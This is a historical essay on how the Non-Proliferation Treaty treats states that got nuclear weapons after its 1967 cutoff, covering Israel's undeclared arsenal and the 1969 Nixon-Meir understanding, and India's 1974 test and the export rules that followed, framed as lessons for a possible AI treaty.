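# States that acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty's recognized five, and what their treatment implies for an AI treaty

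## The treaty's two classes of state and its closing date

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's governments have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. Fiker Institute's *Nuclear Non Proliferation* (2025) puts their number at 191. The treaty divides them into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states, which may keep their arsenals while they negotiate on disarmament. All the others are non-nuclear-weapon states, which agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection.

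Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but the treaty recognizes only five of them as nuclear-weapon states. The other four are Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined but announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Here, "nuclear-armed state" means any of the nine, whatever its legal status. None of the four can become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however long it keeps its weapons and however carefully it guards them. The treaty has no rule by which a state meeting stated criteria can move lawfully from one class of obligations to another. Such a rule would be a "graduation path".

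People who think about rules for artificial intelligence often start from the NPT regime. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, drew lessons from it for AI in the magazine Asterisk, and noted that OpenAI's founders had already called for an equivalent of the nuclear inspectorate for "superintelligence efforts". An AI agreement that gave special rights to the states leading when it was signed would need to settle how to treat a state that caught up later. The NPT's drafters faced the same question in the 1960s and set a closing date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state.

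### One technology for power and for bombs

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a lighter isotope that sustains a chain reaction much more readily, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Weapon designers want something near 90 percent, which the same kind of plant can produce by enriching the uranium further. Bombs can also be made from plutonium. Some of the uranium-238 in reactor fuel turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically for new fuel or for a weapon.

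So fairly few facilities are dangerous. India's delegate V.C. Trivedi made this point during the treaty negotiations, in a speech of 28 September 1967 printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that mines, fuel factories and reactors were no military danger by themselves, and that the plants to control were those that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

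Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares what it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The negotiators had to decide whether safeguards should apply to facilities or to material, and the Soviet side at first preferred a wording about "activities" or facilities. According to a declassified history of the talks (U.S. Department of State, 2018), the American negotiator William Foster replied that the material was what could go into a bomb, and that a rule about material would still bring inspectors into the places that held it. The final text is closer to Foster's position. It covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of a state, which includes natural uranium as well as plutonium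 and enriched uranium. Safeguards this broad are called full-scope. The alternative, common before the treaty and still used outside it, is to safeguard only named facilities and not the rest of a country's program.

Safeguards inspectors can report a suspected violation but cannot stop it. Under a basic agreement they mostly see what the state has declared, and Iraq ran a covert weapons program despite having such an agreement. The IAEA responded in the 1990s with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more access, but only in states that accept it. The treaty also lets its members enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes, so a state can stay compliant while being, in Asterisk's words, "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

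### What each class owes

Five articles carry most of the bargain. In the text on the United Nations disarmament site, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, they come to this:

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Must not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone; must not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | No duty |
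| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them |
| III | No duty to accept safeguards; must not supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards on the material | Must accept full-scope safeguards; same rule on supply |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy; duty to facilitate exchange | Same right and duty, within the limits of Article II |
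| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Same |

Article I forbids help to non-nuclear-weapon states but does not cover help from one nuclear-weapon state to another. This omission was deliberate, though Trivedi wondered aloud whether it was a drafting oversight. U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), the earlier part of the same history, describes a memorandum of November 1966 in which American officials assured the president that the clause would not affect their nuclear cooperation with Britain. Trivedi also objected that the article allowed a nuclear-weapon state to station its weapons on an ally's soil. Lawyers still argue over that practice, which is the subject of Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*.

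Article VI contains the nuclear-weapon states' side of the deal, and it is much looser than Article II. In September 1967 Mexico proposed a version listing specific steps, including an end to all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of weapons and the liquidation of stockpiles. Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recounts in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that Washington and Moscow kept Mexico's general idea but removed the list, because arguing over specific measures could prevent agreement on the whole treaty. Sweden then secured a reference to acting "at an early date", but the article sets no deadline. Inspectors can check this year whether a non-nuclear-weapon state is keeping its promise, but they have no comparable way to test the promise it received in return.

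Article III(2) affects countries that never joined the treaty, because it restricts what parties may supply to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", whether or not that state is a party. Although India has no obligations under the treaty, the obligations of parties that supply it depend on which class India falls into. Recognized status would therefore have had practical value for India in nuclear trade, apart from prestige.

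### A definition that looks backwards

Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

To qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, a country must have both built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A government that had built a bomb by then but not exploded it would not qualify. South Africa built several devices in the 1970s and 1980s, after the deadline, and exploded none. India exploded a device in 1974, seven years too late. China was the last state to qualify, having first tested in October 1964.

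The definition depends only on whether a state manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The size of its arsenal, the security of its storage, its export record and its attitude to disarmament are irrelevant, and no committee has the power to consider them. Because the test concerns a past event, a state cannot gain or lose the status through later conduct. If Britain scrapped every warhead tomorrow, it would still meet the definition.

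### Where the date came from

The talks took place in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. France boycotted it and China had no seat. Eight nonaligned countries, including India, took part, but the co-chairs wrote most of the text. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) concludes that these two countries determined the fate of the treaty's first two articles.

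When the co-chairs exchanged drafts on 25 April 1967, the Soviet version defined a nuclear-weapon state as any nation that had produced a nuclear weapon or explosive by the day the treaty opened for signature, a date not yet known. The joint draft of 24 August 1967 had the definition still used today. It required a state to have exploded a device as well as made one, and it moved the cut-off to a date eight months before the draft.

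According to Timerbaev, the negotiators set a closing date because they feared that a state might make nuclear weapons later, even after the treaty had entered into force, and so move into the nuclear category, which carried lighter obligations. Without the date, a non-nuclear-weapon state that broke Article II by building and exploding a bomb would have met the definition of a nuclear-weapon state, and Article II would no longer have applied to it.

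It is less clear why the drafters chose 1 January 1967 rather than another day after China's test. A date in the past has the advantage that no government can rush to test a bomb before it. The April wording would have given any government close to a bomb an unknown amount of time to do so. Requiring an explosion probably helped too, since other countries can detect a test but cannot easily verify a claim about a secret stockpile, though this is a guess about the drafters' motive.

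American officials wanted to keep the class of nuclear-weapon states small partly because they worried that one state's decision to build the bomb would influence others. In February 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study that expected eight more states to be able to get the bomb within ten years, including India, Israel, Sweden, Japan and Germany. In May 1964 the US arms control agency warned that if India, Israel or Sweden began to make weapons, West Germany would feel that it had accepted second-class status by settling for a share in a joint NATO force. Prestige was also part of the problem, and a treaty that admitted states to the class after a successful test would have made the bomb a way to gain status. An interagency study of India in October 1966 recommended that American diplomats stop using the phrase "nuclear power", because it flattered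 the states that had the bomb, and instead say "nuclear-weapon powers" for those states and "civil nuclear powers" for countries like India.

### What India asked for

India did not ask to be let into the upper class. Trivedi's speech contains no request for a later cut-off or for a rule of admission. It asks for a treaty in which the difference between the classes would hardly matter:

- Every party, nuclear or not, would promise to make no more nuclear weapons from then on.
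- Control would be universal. Trivedi's remedy for a discriminatory safeguards article was to strike out the words "non-nuclear-weapon States".
- The nuclear powers would affirm in a separate article their resolve to disarm. (India would have preferred a specific program and recognized that it could not get one.)
- The ban would not extend to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation.

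The case rested on General Assembly Resolution 2028 of 1965. *NPT at 50* (Kumar, 2020) summarizes the resolution's principles, which included an acceptable balance of responsibilities between the two classes of state. Trivedi argued that there was no balance between "a platitude on the one hand" and a prohibition on the other.

In private, Indian officials also talked about China. L.K. Jha, secretary to the prime minister, went to Moscow and Washington in the spring of 1967 to seek a guarantee against nuclear attack or blackmail. In Geneva that April, Foreign Minister M.C. Chagla asked Foster what security assurances India would get for giving up its nuclear option. When Foster mentioned a possible United Nations resolution, Chagla replied that India could be bombed out of existence before the United Nations finished debating. Foster doubted that an instantaneous American response was realistic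 and pointed to constitutional difficulties. India never got the guarantee it wanted.

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's. IDSA's *NPT@50* reports that India rejected the treaty because it lacked a balance of obligations, its safeguards were not universal, and its limits on peaceful explosions were one-sided. These grounds are close to Trivedi's list. Internal government papers are cooler in tone. Haksar's telegram to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, *Instructions to India’s Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), starts from India's own interests and recalls that India had earlier refused the peace treaty with Japan as unequal. Husain, in *NPT and Security Assurances*, advised against even proposing amendments, since that might imply a commitment to sign.

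Scholars still disagree about how much of India's refusal was principle and how much was a wish to keep the nuclear option open. Kumar calls the decision a puzzle that nobody has conclusively explained. The evidence fits a mixture of the two motives. Jha told the Americans that India's security worries had nothing to do with the treaty, while the American embassy in New Delhi reported that insecurity was one of the main reasons for opposition to it. Australia was also reluctant. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* show its prime minister objecting to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years without knowing what would happen in the region.

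### Changing the text

In principle the parties could rewrite Article IX(3). Article VIII lays down how, and with 191 parties the numbers work out as follows.

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the depositary governments (the United States, Russia and Britain) circulate it. If at least 64 parties, one third, ask for a conference, the depositaries must call one.
2. At least 96 parties must approve. The majority is of all parties, so a state that stays at home in effect votes no.
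3. Those 96 must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors on the day of circulation.
4. The amendment enters into force only when 96 parties have ratified it, and the same states must again all be among them. Even then it binds only the states that have ratified.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the membership as 190, or 191 with North Korea, whose withdrawal is legally contested. The thresholds are 64 and 96 on either count.

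The third step is the hard one. The Board has 35 seats, and in a year when the five nuclear-weapon states and India all hold one, 34 parties each have a veto (India's seat does not count, because India is not a party). The drafters gave Board members a veto deliberately, though they took a while to settle on it. The Soviet Union wanted a veto for the nuclear powers alone. Late in 1966 Foster asked whether Moscow would give one to India too, and Moscow refused. In April 1967, after protests from non-nuclear countries, the Americans proposed dropping the veto and letting a simple majority amend the treaty. The Soviet negotiators asked what would happen if a majority voted to allow everyone peaceful nuclear explosives. Britain proposed a compromise that extended the veto to Board members, partly to reassure West Germany that others could not change its obligations against its will, and Moscow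 accepted it in August. Trivedi called the result a double veto.

No government has formally proposed an amendment to admit a new nuclear-weapon state, which is unsurprising given the obstacles. Only parties can propose amendments, so a state outside the treaty that wants the status needs a party to sponsor it. The sponsor then needs unanimity among rivals. A proposal for India requires China's consent, and one for Israel requires the consent of every Arab state on the Board that year. The other non-nuclear-weapon states would be voting to reward a country for doing what they had promised not to do. Even if all of them agreed, dozens of legislatures would still have to ratify the amendment, including the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote. The newcomer would remain a non-nuclear-weapon state in relation to any party that did not ratify.

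### Outside the treaty without breaking it

By contrast, any state can join as a non-nuclear-weapon state at any time under Article IX(1). India, Pakistan or Israel could do so, but as NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains, each would first have to eliminate its nuclear arsenal and accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Under Article III, the state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA by the day it deposits its accession, and the agreement must enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks. South Africa joined this way in 1991, after dismantling six weapons.

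Whether a country has nuclear weapons, whether it has broken the treaty, and whether it has recognized status are separate questions that are often confused. Only a party can break the treaty, and recognized status depends on Article IX(3) alone. France has nuclear weapons and recognized status, so it does not breach the treaty by having them. Iraq had no nuclear weapon in the 1980s but was in breach because it was a party with a secret program to make one. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons without recognized status, but they have not broken the treaty because they never joined it.

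Israel, India and Pakistan therefore did not violate the NPT by building nuclear weapons, although critics sometimes call each an "illegal nuclear power". Each may have broken other promises, such as a contract that limited an imported reactor to peaceful use. A government that objected to their weapons had to find grounds outside the treaty for acting, or say nothing.

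## Israel's undeclared weapons and the 1969 understanding

Israel has never joined the NPT or confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Outside experts believe it has them, and a common estimate is about 90 warheads. Israelis call the policy of neither confirming nor denying "ambiguity". The policy rests partly on a decision President Nixon made in 1969. American officials had spent most of the 1960s trying to stop the program, but Nixon accepted it on the condition that Israel keep it secret. Much of what outsiders know about that decision comes from declassified papers published by the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr.

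### The visits to Dimona

In 1958, Israel secretly began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. The United States did not identify the site's purpose until December 1960. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) recounts that President Kennedy feared a world of 20 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a decade or two. If Washington could not restrain a small, friendly country, it would have trouble restraining West Germany. Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists see the site, and they visited in 1961 and 1962 and then about once a year until 1969.

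The visitors never found a weapons program, and on 31 December 1967 the State Department told President Johnson that Israel had not started one. According to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), Israel already had a nuclear device by then.

The scientists' main oversight was an underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, which their Israeli hosts kept hidden. The visits were little like safeguards inspections, because Israel controlled what the Americans saw and for how long. After the last visit, in July 1969, the team reported that it could not make a full examination, and the American ambassador asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit, without success. Team members also blamed their own government, which they thought was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort" with pointed questions.

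Suspicion came from other evidence, such as Israel's purchases of uranium and a missile it had ordered from the French firm Dassault. A June 1969 Pentagon paper noted that the missile typically missed by about half a mile, which made it a poor way to deliver ordinary explosives. Meanwhile, Israel began to use the American visits to Dimona in its own defense. When American officials complained about the program that July, Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, pointed to the close look they were getting at the site.

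### A promise with two meanings

Shimon Peres, then deputy defense minister, told Kennedy in 1963 that Israel would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and the government repeated the promise formally from 1965 on. Nobody defined "introduce" until November 1968, when Rabin was negotiating with Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defense, to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets.

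Warnke first presented draft terms that required Israel to forgo nuclear weapons and strategic missiles, sign the NPT and admit inspectors. Rabin answered that this was a lot to ask in return for 50 airplanes, and Johnson told Warnke to back off. Warnke and Rabin then found that they disagreed about what "introduce" meant in Israel's earlier promise about nuclear weapons. Warnke thought a country introduced them by physically possessing them, while Rabin thought it had to test one and make the fact public. Warnke later told Cohen that Rabin's definition made him realize Israel already had the bomb.

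Rabin had an argument for his reading, though it sounds like a dodge. He told Warnke that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter and that deterrence required public acknowledgment. A bomb that no enemy knows about cannot deter one, so on this view it has not yet entered the region's politics. Warnke's reading is closer to ordinary English, but it was much harder to enforce. Only inspectors with free access could establish that Israel had no bomb, whereas other countries could notice a test or an announcement from outside.

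The two governments concluded the sale with an exchange of letters that did not resolve their disagreement. Israel repeated its promise, and Warnke replied that possessing nuclear weapons would count as introducing them. The United States kept the right to cancel undelivered aircraft in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and Warnke made clear in his letter that breaking the promise would be such a circumstance.

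### The review of 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969 with little enthusiasm for the NPT. He supported ratification, but a directive of 5 February barred officials from planning to pressure other countries to sign. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had told two staff members that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere.

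The Pentagon was more worried. In a memorandum of 15 February, which Burr and Cohen published in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (2014), Warnke urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a serious effort to stop Israel's nuclear weapons program. Laird pressed for this, and on 11 April Kissinger ordered a secret study, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). The arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff visited Dimona, had no part in the study.

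Kissinger treated the question of who knew about Israel's weapons as part of the problem from the start. His order asked for options in three situations: the present one, one in which Washington but not the Arabs knew that Israel had completed a device, and one in which both knew that Israel was ready to deploy weapons.

The reply of 30 May is in the same declassified file as Elliot Richardson's memorandum *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969). Richardson was under secretary of state. The drafters set out a range from "hands off" to maximum pressure, with these courses in between:

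- go on using persuasion
- promise Israel all the conventional arms it needed in return for restraint
- threaten to stop supplying arms
- offer a security guarantee
- ask Moscow to limit its arms shipments to the Arab states, and use that to persuade Israel

All the departments agreed that persuasion alone had failed, but they disagreed about threatening to pause deliveries of conventional weapons. State Department officials thought the threat was contradictory, because an Israel short of conventional weapons would have more reason to build nuclear ones. Defense officials replied that Israel's conventional lead was safe for at least a year, so a pause would frighten the government without endangering the country. They put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 percent, though the study gives no basis for the figure.

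Neither department expected Israel to dismantle its program. State proposed that Israel sign the NPT with a tacit understanding that it could have everything short of a completed explosive device. The group's July plan for talks contained a similar concession, in a note that the Israelis were not to see. American officials were thus ready to read "manufacture" in Article II narrowly enough for a state close to having a bomb to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Israel would still have had to stop before assembling a device, and by the summer it was probably too late for that.

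David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote on 14 July that failing to press Israel would "involve us in a conspiracy" that left American security in Israeli hands. Five days later Kissinger sent Nixon a different analysis, which Ynetnews quotes in *Newly released documents show US attempts to halt Israeli nuclear weapons program*. Kissinger warned that public knowledge of the weapons was "almost as dangerous as possession itself" because it might lead Moscow to give the Arabs a nuclear guarantee. At a minimum, he wrote, Washington might want only to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact".

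In his memorandum to Nixon, *Israeli Nuclear Program* (1969), Kissinger also conceded that his idea would make the United States complicit and leave it with a record it could not defend. He added that Israel could let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking any pledge, which is close to what later happened.

### What Nixon and Meir agreed

Nixon approved guidance for talks with Rabin and then cancelled the meeting at which his advisers were to debate the issue, according to the State Department's document collection *The Rogers Plan*. He was "leery" of using the Phantom jets as leverage. When Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July, they could express deep concern but not make threats. They asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether non-introduction meant non-possession, and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying its Jericho missile.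 Rabin postponed his answers, citing the coming Israeli election.

Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. State Department officials had warned Nixon that Israel might well already have a bomb. No known record of the conversation survives in either country's archives. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably acknowledged the capability, openly or tacitly, but this is informed speculation. The best evidence is Kissinger's later message to Nixon, which said the president's main concern had been that Israel "make no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and start no test program.

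The meaning of the promise had by then moved a long way from Warnke's letter.

| Date | Who | What would break the promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1968 | Warnke | Physical possession |
| November 1968 | Rabin | A test and public acknowledgment |
| July 1969 | Richardson and Packard | Possession |
| September 1969 | Nixon, by Kissinger's account | A visible introduction or a test program |
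| October 1969 | Rabin, for his government | Changing from a "non-nuclear weapon country" into a "nuclear weapon country" |

Rabin remarked that the October wording followed the language of the NPT. Kissinger liked this because it let the administration record that Israel had promised to remain a non-nuclear-weapon state as the treaty defines one. But Israel had missed the treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states and could never become one under that definition, so the promise, read literally, added no restriction. When Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording.

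On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House also let the Dimona visits end without telling the officials who dealt with Israel. In June 1970 one of them was still trying to schedule the next visit.

### Why silence suited everyone

Whether Israel tested or declared its weapons mattered more than whether it possessed them, because a test or declaration would have forced other governments to respond. They did not have to respond to possession alone as long as they could avoid acknowledging that they knew about it.

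Israel clearly benefited, since it kept its weapons, received the jets and avoided inspections. It also never asked to be recognized as a nuclear power, so it didn't have to argue that it deserved the weapons, and no government had to grant or refuse recognition.

By staying silent about Israel's bomb, the United States avoided having to enforce its own terms. Under Warnke's letter, proof of the bomb would have been grounds to cancel the Phantoms, and Pentagon officials held that Washington would then have to cancel them. Kissinger also thought that if Nixon withheld the aircraft, he would have to explain why, and the explanation would make the bomb public. The same silence later kept Israel clear of American sanctions law. In 1977 Congress voted to cut off aid to any country outside the recognized five that exploded a nuclear device, but the provision did not cover an undeclared arsenal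 that nobody had tested.

Israel's secrecy about its weapons gave Arab governments and the Soviet Union time. The NSSM 40 study expected that if the weapons became known, Arab states would refuse to ratify the NPT and Egypt would announce its own nuclear program. It estimated that Egypt would need at least ten years to build a bomb, so Egyptian leaders would have faced public demands they could not meet. Moscow would have come under pressure to protect its clients. The Americans thought the Soviets might therefore "have an incentive not to know", as Fox News reported in *Newly released documents show Nixon White House concerns about Israeli nukes*.

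The NPT was fragile in 1969. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and by July Britain and about 20 of the others had ratified it. The study warned that an open Israeli arsenal would give India, Japan and perhaps Australia a new argument against signing. It also said that Israel's delay in signing had so far had little effect outside the Middle East, because Israeli officials kept denying that they had the bomb. When the treaty entered into force in March 1970, no sixth state had declared that it had nuclear weapons.

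### The Vela flash and the Vanunu photographs

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a brief flash, dims as the shock wave blocks the light, and then produces a second, longer flash. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, perhaps working together. A test by Israel would have broken at least half of even Rabin's version of the promise. It would also have breached the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, which Israel had ratified, and triggered the 1977 aid law.

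A panel convened by President Carter's science adviser concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid striking the satellite. Many intelligence analysts disagreed. Carter had written in his diary that February of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright later used underwater sound recordings and radioactive iodine in Australian sheep to argue that the signal came from a nuclear test. Their case is strong, though nobody has proved who was responsible. Carter's government never made an official finding against Israel, so no sanctions followed.

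On 5 October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published photographs and a detailed account of the underground plutonium plant at Dimona. Its source was Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there. Experts who examined the material estimated that Israel had made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons. Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. The Israeli government neither confirmed nor denied the story. American aid continued at about $3 billion a year, and no Arab state left the NPT.

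Kissinger had treated public knowledge of the arsenal as the danger. After 1986 newspaper readers could know about it, yet governments still did not act as if Israel had declared it. This counts against that part of his reasoning and suggests that official acknowledgment mattered more. The comparison with 1969 is imperfect because by 1986 Egypt had made peace with Israel and ratified the NPT, and the treaty was well established.

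By 1975, American officials had long avoided acknowledging Israel's nuclear weapons. When a congressman asked that year what the government knew, the State Department would not endorse the CIA's judgment that Israel had already produced them. Officials feared that if such a statement leaked, it would be treated as fact.

### The complaint of a double standard

Israel's neighbors could see that one country in the region had the bomb and faced no penalty, while the rest were supposed to accept inspection. The complaint reached the Security Council after Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Iraq was an NPT party and the reactor was under safeguards. On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack and called on Israel "urgently" to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel has not done so. The United States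 voted for the resolution after making sure it contained no sanctions.

In 1995 Arab states had more leverage, because the NPT's parties were deciding whether to extend the treaty permanently. Egypt and others resisted doing so while Israel stayed outside it. To win them over, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution did not name Israel but urged all states in the region outside the NPT to join. By 1997 all of them except Israel had done so.

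The zone has not been established. The parties agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on it by 2012, but the organizers never convened one. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the review conference's draft final document over its plan for such a meeting, and the review conference ended without an agreement. Since 2019 the United Nations has held regular sessions on a zone, but Israel and the United States do not attend them. Israel maintains that a zone can only follow peace and mutual recognition. Its officials add that the region's treaty violators, such as Iraq and Libya, were NPT members.

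The dispute sharpened on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iranian officials protested that a state with a secret arsenal outside the treaty had attacked safeguarded facilities in a member state. Israeli leaders answered that Iran had used its membership as cover while enriching uranium close to weapons grade. That September the Associated Press published satellite images of a large new structure at Dimona. The experts it consulted thought it could be a new reactor or a weapons assembly plant, but they could not tell which without inspectors. The 1995 resolution was on the agenda again at the NPT review conference in spring 2026.

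### Did silence help the treaty?

Those who think silence limited proliferation can point out that no Arab state has built a nuclear weapon, and that Egypt, which the study predicted would announce a weapons program, instead ratified the NPT in 1981. An Israeli test in 1969 or 1970 would have made ratification much harder for any Egyptian government. The promise also restrained Israel. Cohen and Burr find that governments of the left and right have kept it, and that Israel avoided any public display of its capability even in the worst hours of the 1973 war.

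This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Arab states lacked the technology to respond quickly and much of the restraint might have occurred anyway. Iraq and Libya did start secret programs, and their leaders cited Israel's unacknowledged arsenal as at least one reason. Secrecy also meant that American officials worked from a policy their president had already abandoned, and that Congress received evasive answers.

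Cohen and Burr conclude that the arrangement has outlived its purpose. They argue that diplomats cannot properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East, or a place for Israel in an updated treaty, while nobody acknowledges that it has the weapons. Acknowledgment would also be risky, because Arab governments and Iran would have to respond to a declared arsenal, and the current treaty would still not recognize Israel as a nuclear-weapon state.

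Much of the disagreement probably arises because the benefits and harms of silence came at different times. Silence helped most around 1970, when the NPT had few members and a sixth declared nuclear power might have discouraged undecided states from joining. The harms came later and have grown as nearly every other state accepted the treaty's limits and Israel's exception became more conspicuous. So far they have been failed conferences and lost trust, and no state has left the NPT because of Israel.

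## India's 1974 explosion and the new rules on nuclear exports

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Unlike Israel, which hid its weapons and never admitted to a test, India announced the explosion the same day, but it denied that the device was a weapon. Other governments had no treaty breach to punish, so they changed the terms on which they sold nuclear goods. By 1992 the main exporters had agreed to sell almost nothing nuclear to a country like India unless it opened its whole program to inspection.

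### The test at Pokhran

At eight in the morning, Indian scientists set off an implosion device, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a fast chain reaction. It was more than 100 meters under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. Two hours later, Foreign Secretary Kewal Singh called in the American chargé d'affaires, David Schneider. Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh said India wanted to keep abreast of the technology for mining and earth moving and remained absolutely committed against military use. Schneider answered that the United States did not think anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one.

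India had a case for calling the explosion "peaceful". Trivedi had argued in 1967 for leaving peaceful explosions out of the NPT's ban, and both superpowers had experimented with nuclear blasts for digging. India's government also made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

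The evidence against India's claim that the test was peaceful is stronger. Hafeez (2024) points out in *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test* that India has never tried to use a nuclear explosion for mining or canal digging. He adds that Raja Ramanna, who led the team behind the test, conceded in a 1997 interview that it was a weapons test. Ramanna's autobiography, which The Wire cites, describes Prime Minister Indira Gandhi overruling two of her closest advisers because India "required such a demonstration". The device was physically a bomb, so "peaceful" could at most describe what India meant to do with the knowledge.

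### What India had promised its suppliers

The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied as aid in the 1950s. The United States provided the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. Canada and India had agreed on the reactor before the IAEA existed, so no international inspectors watched it, and the suppliers had only India's promises about its use. Abraham and Ramana quote the Canadian agreement, under which India would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The American heavy-water contract of 1956 had similar wording.

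Neither contract defined "peaceful", and the suppliers later tried to clarify the term. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device. In 1970 the State Department told India that it would not regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in an explosive as peaceful, whatever the explosive was for. India did not accept this reading. Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), his second message on the day of the test, said that Washington had a problem with the Indian government if the plutonium came from CIRUS. It also reviewed India's public statements and found no deceit in them, since officials had said only that they were studying such explosions.

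The suppliers' reading was the more natural one, and India had known their view for several years before it tested. But a seller cannot normally add a definition to a contract 14 years after signing it. Warnke and Rabin had a similar problem in 1968, when they closed a sale without agreeing on what "introduce" meant in its central promise.

Had India joined the NPT, the word "peaceful" would have been no defense, because Article II bans nuclear explosives of every kind.

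### Canada breaks off, Washington hesitates

Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, and in 1976 it broke off nuclear cooperation with India. The two governments did not sign a new agreement until 2010. The Soviet Union had tried to talk India out of testing, but it did not criticize the test afterwards. It soon took the opportunity to supply what Canada had withheld, though only under safeguards.

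Kissinger, by then secretary of state, was in the Middle East when the news came. In a message to his deputy Brent Scowcroft the next day, Kissinger (1974) called it "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction". Condemnation would antagonize India to no benefit, he wrote, and would have only a marginal effect on other countries' programs. American spokesmen were to comment only if asked, and then only to restate the general policy against proliferation. Officials in Washington had drafted a stronger statement, but it was rejected, according to Frontline's *Kissinger and India's Bomb*.

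Schneider had warned against this sort of response in September 1972, when he told British diplomats that a weak American reaction would suggest that Washington would acquiesce if other countries followed India. Washington was also slow to admit its own part. On the day of the test, the State Department's intelligence bureau told Kissinger how Canada and the United States had inadvertently helped India make the plutonium. Yet Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, finds that the Ford administration could deny until the summer of 1976 that India might have used American material.

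### Why the response fell on trade

The explosion did not change India's legal position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967, and other governments could not expel India because it had never joined.

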